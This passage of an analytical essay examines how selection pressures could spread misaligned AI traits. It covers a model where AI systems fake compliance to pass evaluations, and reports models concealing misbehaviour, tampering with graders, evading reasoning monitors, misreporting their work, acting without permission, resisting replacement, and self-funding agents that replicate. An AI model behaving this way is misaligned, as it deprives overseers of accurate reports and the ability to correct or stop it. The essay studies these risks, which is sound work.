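The upper bound exists because compliant instances can still be penalised by mistake, and a harsher penalty makes each mistake more damaging. The burden of display stays the same however harsh the penalty is, so beyond some point display protects an instance better than good behaviour does.

Lo and Zhao's example sets the cost of compliance at 0.10, the error rate at 0.10, the cost of display at 0.15 and the cost of escape at 0.20. The lower bound is 0.10/0.81, or about 0.123, and the upper bound is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.556. Compliance therefore wins only if the penalty lies between those two figures. The paper gives the growth factors at three penalties, here divided by m:

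| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Winner | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

At a penalty of 0.9, self-directed instances that make no effort to hide almost disappear, so the policy appears to work, but the most successful type, display, is also self-directed. Lo and Zhao describe this as a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Display would spread gradually, gaining about 3.8 per cent on compliance in each cycle. If the two types began in equal numbers, display would be about 45 per cent more common after ten cycles, which would take between two and a half and ten years.

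The range of useful penalties depends heavily on how often the judges are wrong. With the same three costs, the formulas give:

| Error rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Penalties at which compliance wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.104 | 2.778 | Any above 0.104 |
| 0.10 | 0.123 | 0.556 | Between 0.123 and 0.556 |
| 0.20 | 0.161 | 0.278 | Between 0.161 and 0.278 |
| 0.30 | 0.233 | 0.185 | None |

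A penalty cannot exceed 1, at which a system loses all its offspring, so the upper bound has no effect at error rates from 0.02 to about 0.056. Above about 0.27, the lower bound exceeds the upper one, so no penalty makes compliance win. At 0.30, self-direction wins under penalties up to about 0.214, and display wins under higher ones.

The burden of faking good behaviour matters as much as the error rate. If that burden were 0.11 instead of 0.15, the upper bound at an error rate of 0.10 would fall to 0.111, below the lower bound, and again no penalty would work. If it were 0.20, even the harshest penalty would favour compliance. A gatekeeper who can't judge more accurately could therefore try to make the test harder to fake, for example by observing systems over long periods of real work.

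If people control every copy, the escape type is ruled out. This makes no difference to the example, because display takes fewer resources than escape and already sets the upper bound. The model can therefore produce the wrong traits even when every copy is authorised.

This result relies on the questionable assumption that judges wrongly penalise 10 per cent of compliant instances but never catch a displaying one. If they caught 5 per cent of displaying instances, compliance would have the higher growth factor even at the maximum penalty, at 0.810 against 0.808 for display. Lo and Zhao's assumption makes most sense if systems that have adapted to a test look better to the judges than honest systems do. They point to a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that was visible in their reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the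 models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which some 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. These cases are evidence that display happens, but they do not show how much it reduces growth or how often judges would miss it.

All four types exist at the start of the model, so it does not explain where the display type comes from. Boudry and Friederich's point that a system with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish therefore still holds. But display can spread in the model without any system intending to deceive, because the evaluators make more copies of a self-directed system that happens to score well on the evaluation.

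Lo and Zhao warn that the quantities in their model are hard to estimate and that readers should treat its thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts. They define alignment by behaviour and do not model the aims of AI systems. A capable system might anticipate what people select for and deliberately change its behaviour, and the model's display type represents this only crudely. They also do not model the organisations that develop and deploy AI, so π stands for the combined effect of decisions by many companies and customers. They also consider how people could lose the independence needed to judge AI at all, and how selection changes after control ends.

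### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal why the company shelved the model. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

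The model had improved in other ways, writing better, handling complex jobs on its own and showing less "model laziness", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Jain told the Journal that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, and OpenAI wanted a model that respected its limits but kept working when a task became hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also describes a choice between persistence and staying within authorised limits.

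As in the invented example of persistence and overreach, training against laziness seems to have also made the model less willing to stop and ask. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI had not yet investigated the root cause when it cancelled the release, and a separate change in training could have produced the dishonesty.

OpenAI had the same power over copies in both cases, but in 2026 it could refuse to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it had tests for the traits that had gone wrong. In April 2025 it had no sycophancy test, and its only evidence against the good numbers was a few testers' impressions. The 2026 refusal also came at a commercially awkward time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* points out that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day and that OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin.

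A developer can cancel a model's release and still build new models from the same base. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to use the same base model for future generations of GPT-6 and to train it with rewards for correct behaviour. Returning to the base model would leave the bad traits behind if they arose during Astra's later training, but if they were already in the base model, future versions would inherit them unless further training removed them. Test scores would improve whether that training made a model more honest or only better at passing honesty tests.

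In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model. OpenAI said it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations and the obstacles it met, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). It also scored 15 percentage points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, at about a third of the cost. If OpenAI's own measurements are right, a model can become more capable and better behaved at the same time.

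GPT-6.2 Astra was released three weeks later. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the model's safety documentation, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. This is close to one of the faults that led to GPT-6.1 Astra being shelved, but OpenAI's comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better or worse than GPT-6.1 Astra. It is also unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra was built from GPT-6.1 Astra's base model.

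The same documentation reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and that it was better in some tests at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. thezvi argues that similar alignment scores may hide a decline because the tests become more misleading. In Lo and Zhao's model, this would mean a higher error rate or a lower cost of display, either of which would narrow the range of penalties that favour compliance.

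### Competition between gatekeepers

A gatekeeper may know that a system has a bad trait and still feel unable to refuse it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a broad version of this argument. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. That need weakens as AI takes over more of these roles. Companies and states also come under pressure to hand more work and decisions to AI, because rivals that do so can act faster and more cheaply. Those that hold back lose customers or influence, and so lose much of their say over which systems spread. People can keep the formal right to refuse throughout this process but find it harder and harder to use.

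Hendrycks made a similar argument about firms choosing between AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues extend it to institutions and add that these put pressure on one another. For example, a government that depends on a fast-growing AI industry for tax revenue has less reason to restrain that industry. Their argument is about where incentives lead over many years, so no single product launch can confirm it.

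In Lo and Zhao's model, competition could lower the penalty on self-direction. Suppose a company intends to cut the copies of systems it judges self-directed by 30 per cent, which is within the range that favours compliance. If fear of losing customers stops it from doing so in three cases out of five, the average penalty is 12 per cent. This is just below the range's lower bound of 12.3 per cent, so selection favours self-direction even though the company's evaluations are as accurate as before.

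In February 2026, Anthropic openly rolled back its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's rivals can catch up within weeks. After it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook the model on some coding tests, and Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on Artificial Analysis's index and launched at a lower price, Mynavi News reports. OpenAI responded in November by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and cutting its input and output prices by 20 per cent.

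The reply is that markets, courts and regulators punish bad traits as well as slow products. Boudry and Friederich argued this using the examples of airlines and nuclear power, and OpenAI's recent history offers some support. The company withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o within days. In August 2026 it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Axios suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the day a competitor launched a new model. It also advertised GPT-6.1 Terra's honesty and respect for limits, presumably because customers who give an agent access to their accounts care about both.

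OpenAI was also under growing legal pressure when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued the company in June 2026, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. It is therefore hard to tell how much OpenAI's own standards, its customers or the threat of legal action influenced the decision. But competition did not force OpenAI to release every model it had ready.

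These refusals were short, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month after announcing the delay, and GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the cancelled release. It may have fixed the most serious problems in that time. But Kulveit and colleagues would expect developers to refuse for shorter periods and accept worse traits as rivals improve. Two delays within two months are too few to show such a trend.

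Markets and courts also depend on somebody discovering the harm and tracing it to its source. Flattery was easy to spot, but a line missing from an agent's report may never be noticed. Higher fines alone would not solve this. If evaluators often make mistakes and faking is easy, a harsher penalty can favour display, as in Lo and Zhao's example. More accurate testing avoids that problem. Engadget reports that Uthmeier asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Asianet Newsable describes a request to stop it from deploying them without outside safety checks. Either measure could reduce evaluation errors if outside examiners tested for traits that OpenAI and its customers had overlooked.

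## Can AI systems win over people who keep them running?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before customers had used it, so nobody outside the company missed it. Withdrawing a model is harder when people have talked to it every day for a year. Some of them become patrons, people who fund, host, promote or defend an AI system because of how it behaves toward them. Patrons agree to the copies they pay for, which satisfies the third step of the objection from human control. But they seldom design the systems they support, and the fourth step fails if they want traits that the designers are trying to remove.

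### How patronage spreads a trait

1. AI systems differ in how they treat people. One is warm and agreeable, for example, and another is brisk.
2. Some users grow attached to a system because of this behaviour.
3. Those users help to keep it running. They pay for it, host it on their own machines, post its prompts or weights for others to use, or press its maker not to withdraw it.
4. The copies that survive or appear as a result behave in the same way, because they run from the same weights or text files, and so they attract more patrons.

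The system needs no aim for this to happen, any more than Hendrycks's liver fluke did.

Even when two chatbots recruit equally well, users' attachment can determine whether each one gains or loses users overall. Suppose each user of a chatbot brings in r new users a month on average, and a fraction q of users leave. After t months, n₀ users become n₀(1 + r − q)ᵗ. Two chatbots start with 1,000 users each, and both have r = 0.08. The first loses 5 per cent of its users a month and the second loses 10 per cent. After two years, the first has about 2,030 users and the second about 620. The formula does not measure whether the people who stayed were better off for it.

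### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

The best-documented case of people trying to keep an AI model running is the user protest against the retirement of GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn a sycophantic update to the model in April 2025. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests spread on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

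On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for a second time on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. A petition to keep it passed 20,000 signatures, and some users reportedly wrote to OpenAI's investors Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. OpenAI retired the model as scheduled.

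The campaign continued with smaller demands. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* describes a vigil on 28 February, when about thirty people brought several hundred paper cranes to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by 11 October. By then the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and one asking for the weights had 472.

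Two studies looked at what the campaigners wrote. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the first removal. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave an explicit reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent mentioned the lack of an equal replacement.

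These figures describe campaigners, who may differ from other users of GPT-4o. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and those Wu studied came from 6,270. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, to sort the posts into categories.

The campaigners and the people who build ChatGPT disagreed about GPT-4o. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of several GPT models, reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. On that view, users' attachment is a safety problem because it makes it harder for the developer to withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful.

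Users who objected to losing GPT-4o delayed its retirement from ChatGPT by only 190 days. They may have had a more lasting effect on its successors, because a developer can carry a popular trait over to later models. OpenAI said that these users' feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained more personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

Wu notes that OpenAI had also presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o because it produced less unhealthy emotional reliance. The company was trying to keep the model's warmth without making users dependent on it. How well that works depends on how closely the two traits vary together, which is the covariance in the breeder's equation. Nobody has published an estimate of it.

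### Staying available is different from gaining ground

A patron can keep an old model available without making it more common. Selection favours a system, in the sense that matters here, only if its share of all AI use grows. In the two-chatbot example, the more popular chatbot grew by 3 per cent a month. If total AI use grew by 5 per cent a month, that chatbot's share would fall by 37 per cent over two years, even though its users would double.

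GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, but six months after losing that position it had only 0.1 per cent of daily users. ITHome reports that supporters of the weights petition dispute this figure as a measure of popularity, because free users could not select GPT-4o and subscribers had to switch back to it manually. Their objection is reasonable, and it also shows how much OpenAI's control of the default mattered, since most people use whatever model opens when they start the program.

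After February, developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the service that lets outside software use its models. But OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version many campaigners preferred, from the API on 17 February. The remaining GPT-4o models are due to be removed on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

Three days before GPT-4o's retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to build replacements. Without the weights, such a replacement can imitate GPT-4o's manner but can't reproduce the model. It resembles the agents defined by text files, whose personality can move from one model to another and change slightly in the process.

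### Why Anthropic preserves retired models

In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons:

- Some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when faced with replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival by ethical means where it could, but took harmful actions when it had no other option.
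- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express, but it doesn't promise to act on those preferences. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi welcomed these steps as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. *Save GPT-4o* (2026), a petition addressed to OpenAI, cites them as a precedent.

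A model's stored weights are a very weak form of reproduction, because they aren't running or serving anyone, although Anthropic can start the model again. Anthropic keeps the weights of all its released models, so being lovable or resisting replacement gives a model no advantage over the others.

Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 3 is closer to patronage. The company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying subscribers, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says Anthropic chose this model partly because many users and staff loved its character, and describes the model as sensitive, playful and prone to philosophical monologues. Anthropic also gave the model a place to publish essays, as the model had requested in its interview.

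Opus 3's behaviour won it running copies that other retired models did not get. Anthropic has not promised to keep its other models running, since the cost of serving old models rises roughly in line with their number. That cost limits how many favourites a company can keep, so models compete for the places. Anthropic considered Opus 3 its most aligned model at release, so in this case the developer and the patrons liked much the same traits.

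### Personas that spread through their users

A persona is a character that a chatbot plays consistently. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post by Lopez on the forum LessWrong, described personas whose users went on to spread them. These users published manifestos on a persona's behalf and posted "seeds", prompts that other people could paste into a chatbot to produce a similar character. Many of the texts focused on spirals, so the characters became known as spiral personas.

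If the account is right, these personas come closer to reproduction than GPT-4o did. The seed is a short text that anyone can copy or edit, and users can post it without permission from the model's developer. Even though Lopez regards the personas as parasites, Lopez offered to archive them for users who still cared for their AI but felt the relationship was unhealthy, and perhaps to run the personas together if funding came.

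Accounts of "parasitic AI" rest on much weaker evidence than the evidence about GPT-4o. nyx (2026), in *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, says Lopez worked through a year of public material from attached users. The investigator for a similar account, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, searched "hundreds if not thousands" of Reddit accounts and found people posting on behalf of AIs. A search of this kind can show that such posts exist but not how common they are among chatbot users, because it targets striking cases and has no comparison group. Readers also can't tell which parts of a manifesto the user wrote, or whether the user was playing a game.

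The personas may also look alike for a simpler reason. Many people were talking to the same few models, and the same weights may produce a similar character whenever a user steers the conversation towards mysticism. The personas would then be similar even if none descended from another. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could give a seed to randomly chosen users and compare how often the persona appears with and without it. They could also check whether small changes in a seed's wording turn up in later copies, and whether some versions spread faster.

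*Persona Parasitology* makes a related complaint, that writers had described the personas as parasites without asking what predictions follow. In biology, a parasite that passes quickly to new hosts can harm its present one and still spread, whereas a parasite that depends on a single host for a long time does better if the host stays well. By analogy, personas that spread through public posts should harm their users more than personas that live on one person's subscription. Nobody has tested this. The essay *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, drafted with AI assistance, nevertheless claims that GPT-4o created a religion to propagate itself through human hosts. That claim requires evidence of a purpose, which a collection of posts does not provide.

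### Truth Terminal

People have given money directly to an AI persona called Truth Terminal. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist in New Zealand, built it by fine-tuning an open model. In 2024 he gave it an account on X, where it posted obscene jokes and talked about an invented religion. That July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as an unconditional grant. In October, a stranger created a cryptocurrency, GOAT, based on the jokes. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, and people sent large amounts of it to the bot's digital wallet. GOAT's total value briefly exceeded $1 billion in November.

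Andreessen's gift alone would have paid for about three months of nonstop running at $22.50 an hour, the cost of Anthropic's research agents. It would have lasted much longer for a bot that only writes posts, which costs less to run. But many people who sent GOAT were presumably speculating, since a mention from a famous bot could raise the price of their holdings. Ayrey also kept control of the account and the wallet and could have stopped the bot at any time. The money did not produce a population of copies competing with other agents, and the gifts don't show whether an agent can earn a steady income.

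### How well AI raises money

The best evidence that AI can persuade people to donate comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The researchers chose Save the Children as the charity to give the canvassers their best chance, since the firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered up to £1,000 to the most successful.

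The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,888 participants to a text conversation with Claude, a canvasser, or an AI that discussed a neutral subject, and did not tell them whether their partner was human. Conversations in which the partner tried to persuade them typically lasted about ten minutes. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Each participant then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children.

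| Partner | Participants | Extra donation compared with the neutral chat | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3 pence | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6 pence | 1.5 to 11.6 |

Claude was thus more than three times as effective. Compared with the canvassers, it raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points and also raised the average gift.

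The setting favored the AI because the canvassers could not paste in prepared text or begin typing before the other person had replied. In a related experiment on political opinions, the same team slowed AI to human speed and limited it to messages of human length, and its advantage over trained debaters disappeared. Canvassers might also do better in person. The sums were small. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

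Hackenburg and colleagues did not test appeals for an AI's own upkeep. Their participants did not know what they were talking to, whereas people asked to fund an AI would know that the money was for a machine. Many would probably give less for an AI's server bill than for children. On the other hand, the participants had no prior relationship with Claude, while GPT-4o's patrons had known their model for months. A chatbot that talks to its user every day can also repeat an appeal before the effect of the last one fades. The researchers list repeated conversations among the questions for future work. So far, the experiment supports only the general claim that AI can persuade people to give money.

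### Is patronage ordinary consumer choice?

People who defend a chatbot may simply be customers who like a product. ChatGPT users also petitioned OpenAI in November 2026 to keep an older voice feature, partly for professional and accessibility reasons, according to *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). ITHome reports that some autistic users said GPT-4o helped them sort out their feelings and express themselves. These users may know better than OpenAI's staff what is good for them. OpenAI made the final decision each time, so on this account people remained in charge.

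Attachment doesn't prove manipulation, and most of the posts that Lai and Wu studied expressed no relationship with the model. But consumer choice is a good check on a product only when customers can judge it independently. A chatbot can influence that judgment in private conversation, and a user who has come to rely on its approval may struggle to notice that the approval is doing harm. Consumer choice is one of the means of human control that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken.

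GPT-4o may have caused serious harm. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports eight lawsuits alleging that the model's affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. When OpenAI explained why it retired the model, it mentioned low usage and better successors, not these harms.

The fourth step would fail wherever patrons and designers wanted different traits, even if every patron chose freely and wisely. OpenAI prevailed in its disagreement with users over GPT-4o because only OpenAI had the model's weights. If it had published them, users could have kept the model running on rented machines without the company's permission.

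## Can an AI agent earn enough to pay for its own computing?

Even if GPT-4o's supporters had had its weights, they would have had to keep paying for machines to run it. A self-funding agent would need no supporters, because its income would cover its running costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that such agents are a near-term possibility. People would still sell the agent computing time and buy its work, so in a sense they would still grant it resources, as the second step of the objection from human control requires. But each would only be making an ordinary sale or purchase, and nobody would have to decide that the agent should exist.

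### The conditions for survival and growth

An agent can keep running if its revenue at least covers its running costs. Qu and colleagues apply this test to expected revenue over a period such as a day or a week. They divide the costs into model use, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts.

A population of agents grows only if the agents earn enough to more than replace the copies that people shut down. Suppose every agent spends its whole surplus on new copies. Setting up a copy costs S, which includes its running costs before it makes its first sale, and hosts shut down a fraction d of all copies each day. N copies then produce a surplus of N(r − k), which pays for N(r − k)/S new ones, while Nd copies disappear. The next day's population is:

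N × [1 + (r − k)/S − d]

It grows only if (r − k)/S is greater than d.

If an agent earns $60 a day, costs $48 a day to run and costs $150 to copy, its daily surplus of $12 pays for 8 per cent of a new copy.

| Copies shut down each day | Daily change in population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8% | Doubles in about 9 days |
| 5% | +3% | Doubles in about 23 days |
| 8% | 0 | Stays the same |
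| 10% | −2% | Halves in about 34 days |

A running cost of $48 a day, or $2 an hour, is plausible for an agent that uses a cheap model. Qu and colleagues cite the developer MiniMax's figure of roughly $1 an hour for its M2.5 model, or $24 a day. Renting a whole chip at $3 an hour would cost $72 a day, though several agents can share one. Anthropic's research agents, at $22.50 an hour, would cost $540 a day. If the daily running cost, k, were $24, the imaginary population would grow by 24 per cent a day before shutdowns, but at $72 every copy would lose money.

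Qu and colleagues use a similar comparison, between how fast agents replicate and how fast people take them down, to answer the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent self-funding agents. They argue that because an agent can spread across several providers and countries, central control affects how common such agents are but cannot rule them out. They add that even a few could do serious harm, as early computer viruses did. That may be true, but natural selection depends on how many agents there are, and the population in the example would shrink even if hosts shut down only 10 per cent of copies a day.

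The growth condition also affects how much owners can expect to receive. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy passes part of its surplus to the developer. If the developer took half of the $12, growth before shutdowns would fall from 8 to 4 per cent a day. With 5 per cent of copies shut down each day, the population would shrink, while a population of copies that kept all their earnings would still grow by 3 per cent a day. Selection would therefore favour agents that paid their owners nothing.

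### Paying and getting paid through x402

Software can hold a cryptocurrency wallet because spending from one requires only its secret key, whereas banks check their customers' identities. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, warns against concluding that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The wallet lets the agent pay without a person approving each transaction, but whoever administers the agent's server can still switch the agent off.

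x402 is a protocol that lets agents pay for things over the web. It takes its name from HTTP 402, "Payment Required", a long-unused code with which a web server can ask for money. A purchase has four steps:

1. The agent requests something that costs money, such as a piece of data.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its payment terms.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer the price in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a dollar.
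4. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and pays the network fee.

x402 has handled an enormous number of payments, which some people have taken as proof that an economy of AI agents already exists. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, checked this claim on Base, one of the main blockchains that x402 uses. Between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, they counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. They then traced which wallets had supplied one another's money, to find out how often a payment reached anyone outside the payer's own group.

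| Where the money went | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or round a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| To a linked wallet in a group that is not fully closed | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| To a wallet with no known link to the payer | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

One operator sent $40 or $50 to each of 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to a central wallet. The central wallet sent about 98 per cent of what it received back to the wallet that had first supplied the money. Inflating the payment count this way costs operators little because facilitators cover the network fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at only about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. Some payments between linked wallets may have a legitimate purpose, such as a platform's internal bookkeeping for its customers.

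Only $187,861 can be shown to have gone to services in the main x402 catalogue from payers with no known link to the service they paid. That is $671 a day over the 280 days, enough to run about 14 agents at $48 a day each. If every payment not shown to be fictitious were genuine, the total would be $20.3 million, enough for about 1,500 agents. Even the lower figure may overstate what agents earned, because ordinary companies also sell through x402. The 624 listed wallets that had ever received a payment had a median lifetime income of $3.96. Agents can also earn money through ordinary payment services, which these records do not cover.

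### Automaton

Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program released in February 2026, is an attempt to build a self-funding agent that reproduces. Its makers claim it is the first AI that can support itself, reproduce and evolve without human involvement. On its first run, the program creates a wallet and starts following its creator's initial instruction. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. When the balance reaches zero, it stops.

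According to its makers, a successful Automaton can rent a new server, put money in a child agent's wallet and write the child's opening instruction. It can also edit most of its own code, which would give later generations a source of variation. It cannot edit a short set of rules that forbid harming people and require it to earn money through honest work, and it passes these rules on to every child.

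The documentation describes a design. It gives no figures for how much Automatons have earned, how many have survived or who supplied their starting money, and no independent researcher appears to have published any. It includes a command that lets a creator add money to an Automaton's balance, so a long-lived Automaton might be supported by paying customers or only by its owner. The public ledger would show the transfers, but *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of crypto investment agents, points out that such records show what an agent did and not who or what initiated it. The study found that the vast majority of the "agents" it surveyed did not trade autonomously.

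Automatons register their identities through a public standard called ERC-8004. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95 per cent of some 34,000 registered agents were inactive. It gives no separate figure for Automatons, but it shows that the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents are working.

Automatons run on Conway Cloud, which rents out servers and access to AI models for stablecoins. Christopher (2026) reports in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that customers need no account or identity check, but that nobody had yet verified whether the service could deliver at any meaningful scale. Automaton's creator, who uses the name Sigil, wrote of buying more physical servers for the cloud. Sigil could presumably turn those servers off, and the developers of the closed models on offer, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, could stop supplying them.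 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticised the project for weakening human oversight by letting agents act for longer before people can correct them.

### Reproduction in Spore.fun

Spore.fun, an earlier experiment, did produce several generations of agents. It began in December 2024 on servers run by Phala Network, a company that rents out secure computing. Each agent launched its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency with no use beyond trading and jokes, and promoted it on X. An agent could reproduce once its coin reached a valuation of $500,000. The child inherited its parent's settings with random changes, such as how often it posted. The rules required agents that missed the target to destroy themselves.

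Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied the agents' posts and blockchain records and interviewed the developers. The original agent had two children, followed by six agents in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants had stopped. The original was still running, and its wallet held $114,072, enough to cover about six and a half years at $48 a day.

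Spore.fun therefore shows that an agent can raise enough money to survive and trigger its own reproduction. But the money came from people trading coins, most of whom presumably hoped to sell at a higher price. A valuation of $500,000 is the current price multiplied by the total number of coins, so it does not mean that anyone paid $500,000. Hu and Rong found that bursts of public attention could affect an agent's prospects more than its coded traits did. Because the experiment had only 13 births and market sentiment had such a strong influence, it provides little evidence about which traits selection would favour over time.

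Hu and Rong describe a good deal of human intervention in Spore.fun, although Phala claims that the project's agents evolve without any. Traders, many of them using bots, bought up new coins as soon as a child agent launched them, which left the child with little money. The developers changed the launch procedure twice in response, and Hu and Rong consider those changes crucial to the survival of later generations. The developers also had a switch that could stop any agent.

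### Revenue, profit and unpaid help

An agent's sales figures are weak evidence of whether it could support itself. A shop-keeping agent might sell $100 of goods a day and pay $40 to suppliers and payment companies. Model fees and server rent take another $48, leaving a profit of $12. But if the owner also spends 15 minutes a day logging in to accounts and fixing errors, and that time is worth $60 an hour, the business loses $3 a day. The agent can keep running if the owner works for free, but it then depends on someone who can stop.

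In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model gave too many discounts, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and lost money. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools for tracking costs and added a second agent as chief executive. Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. People still did the physical work in both phases.

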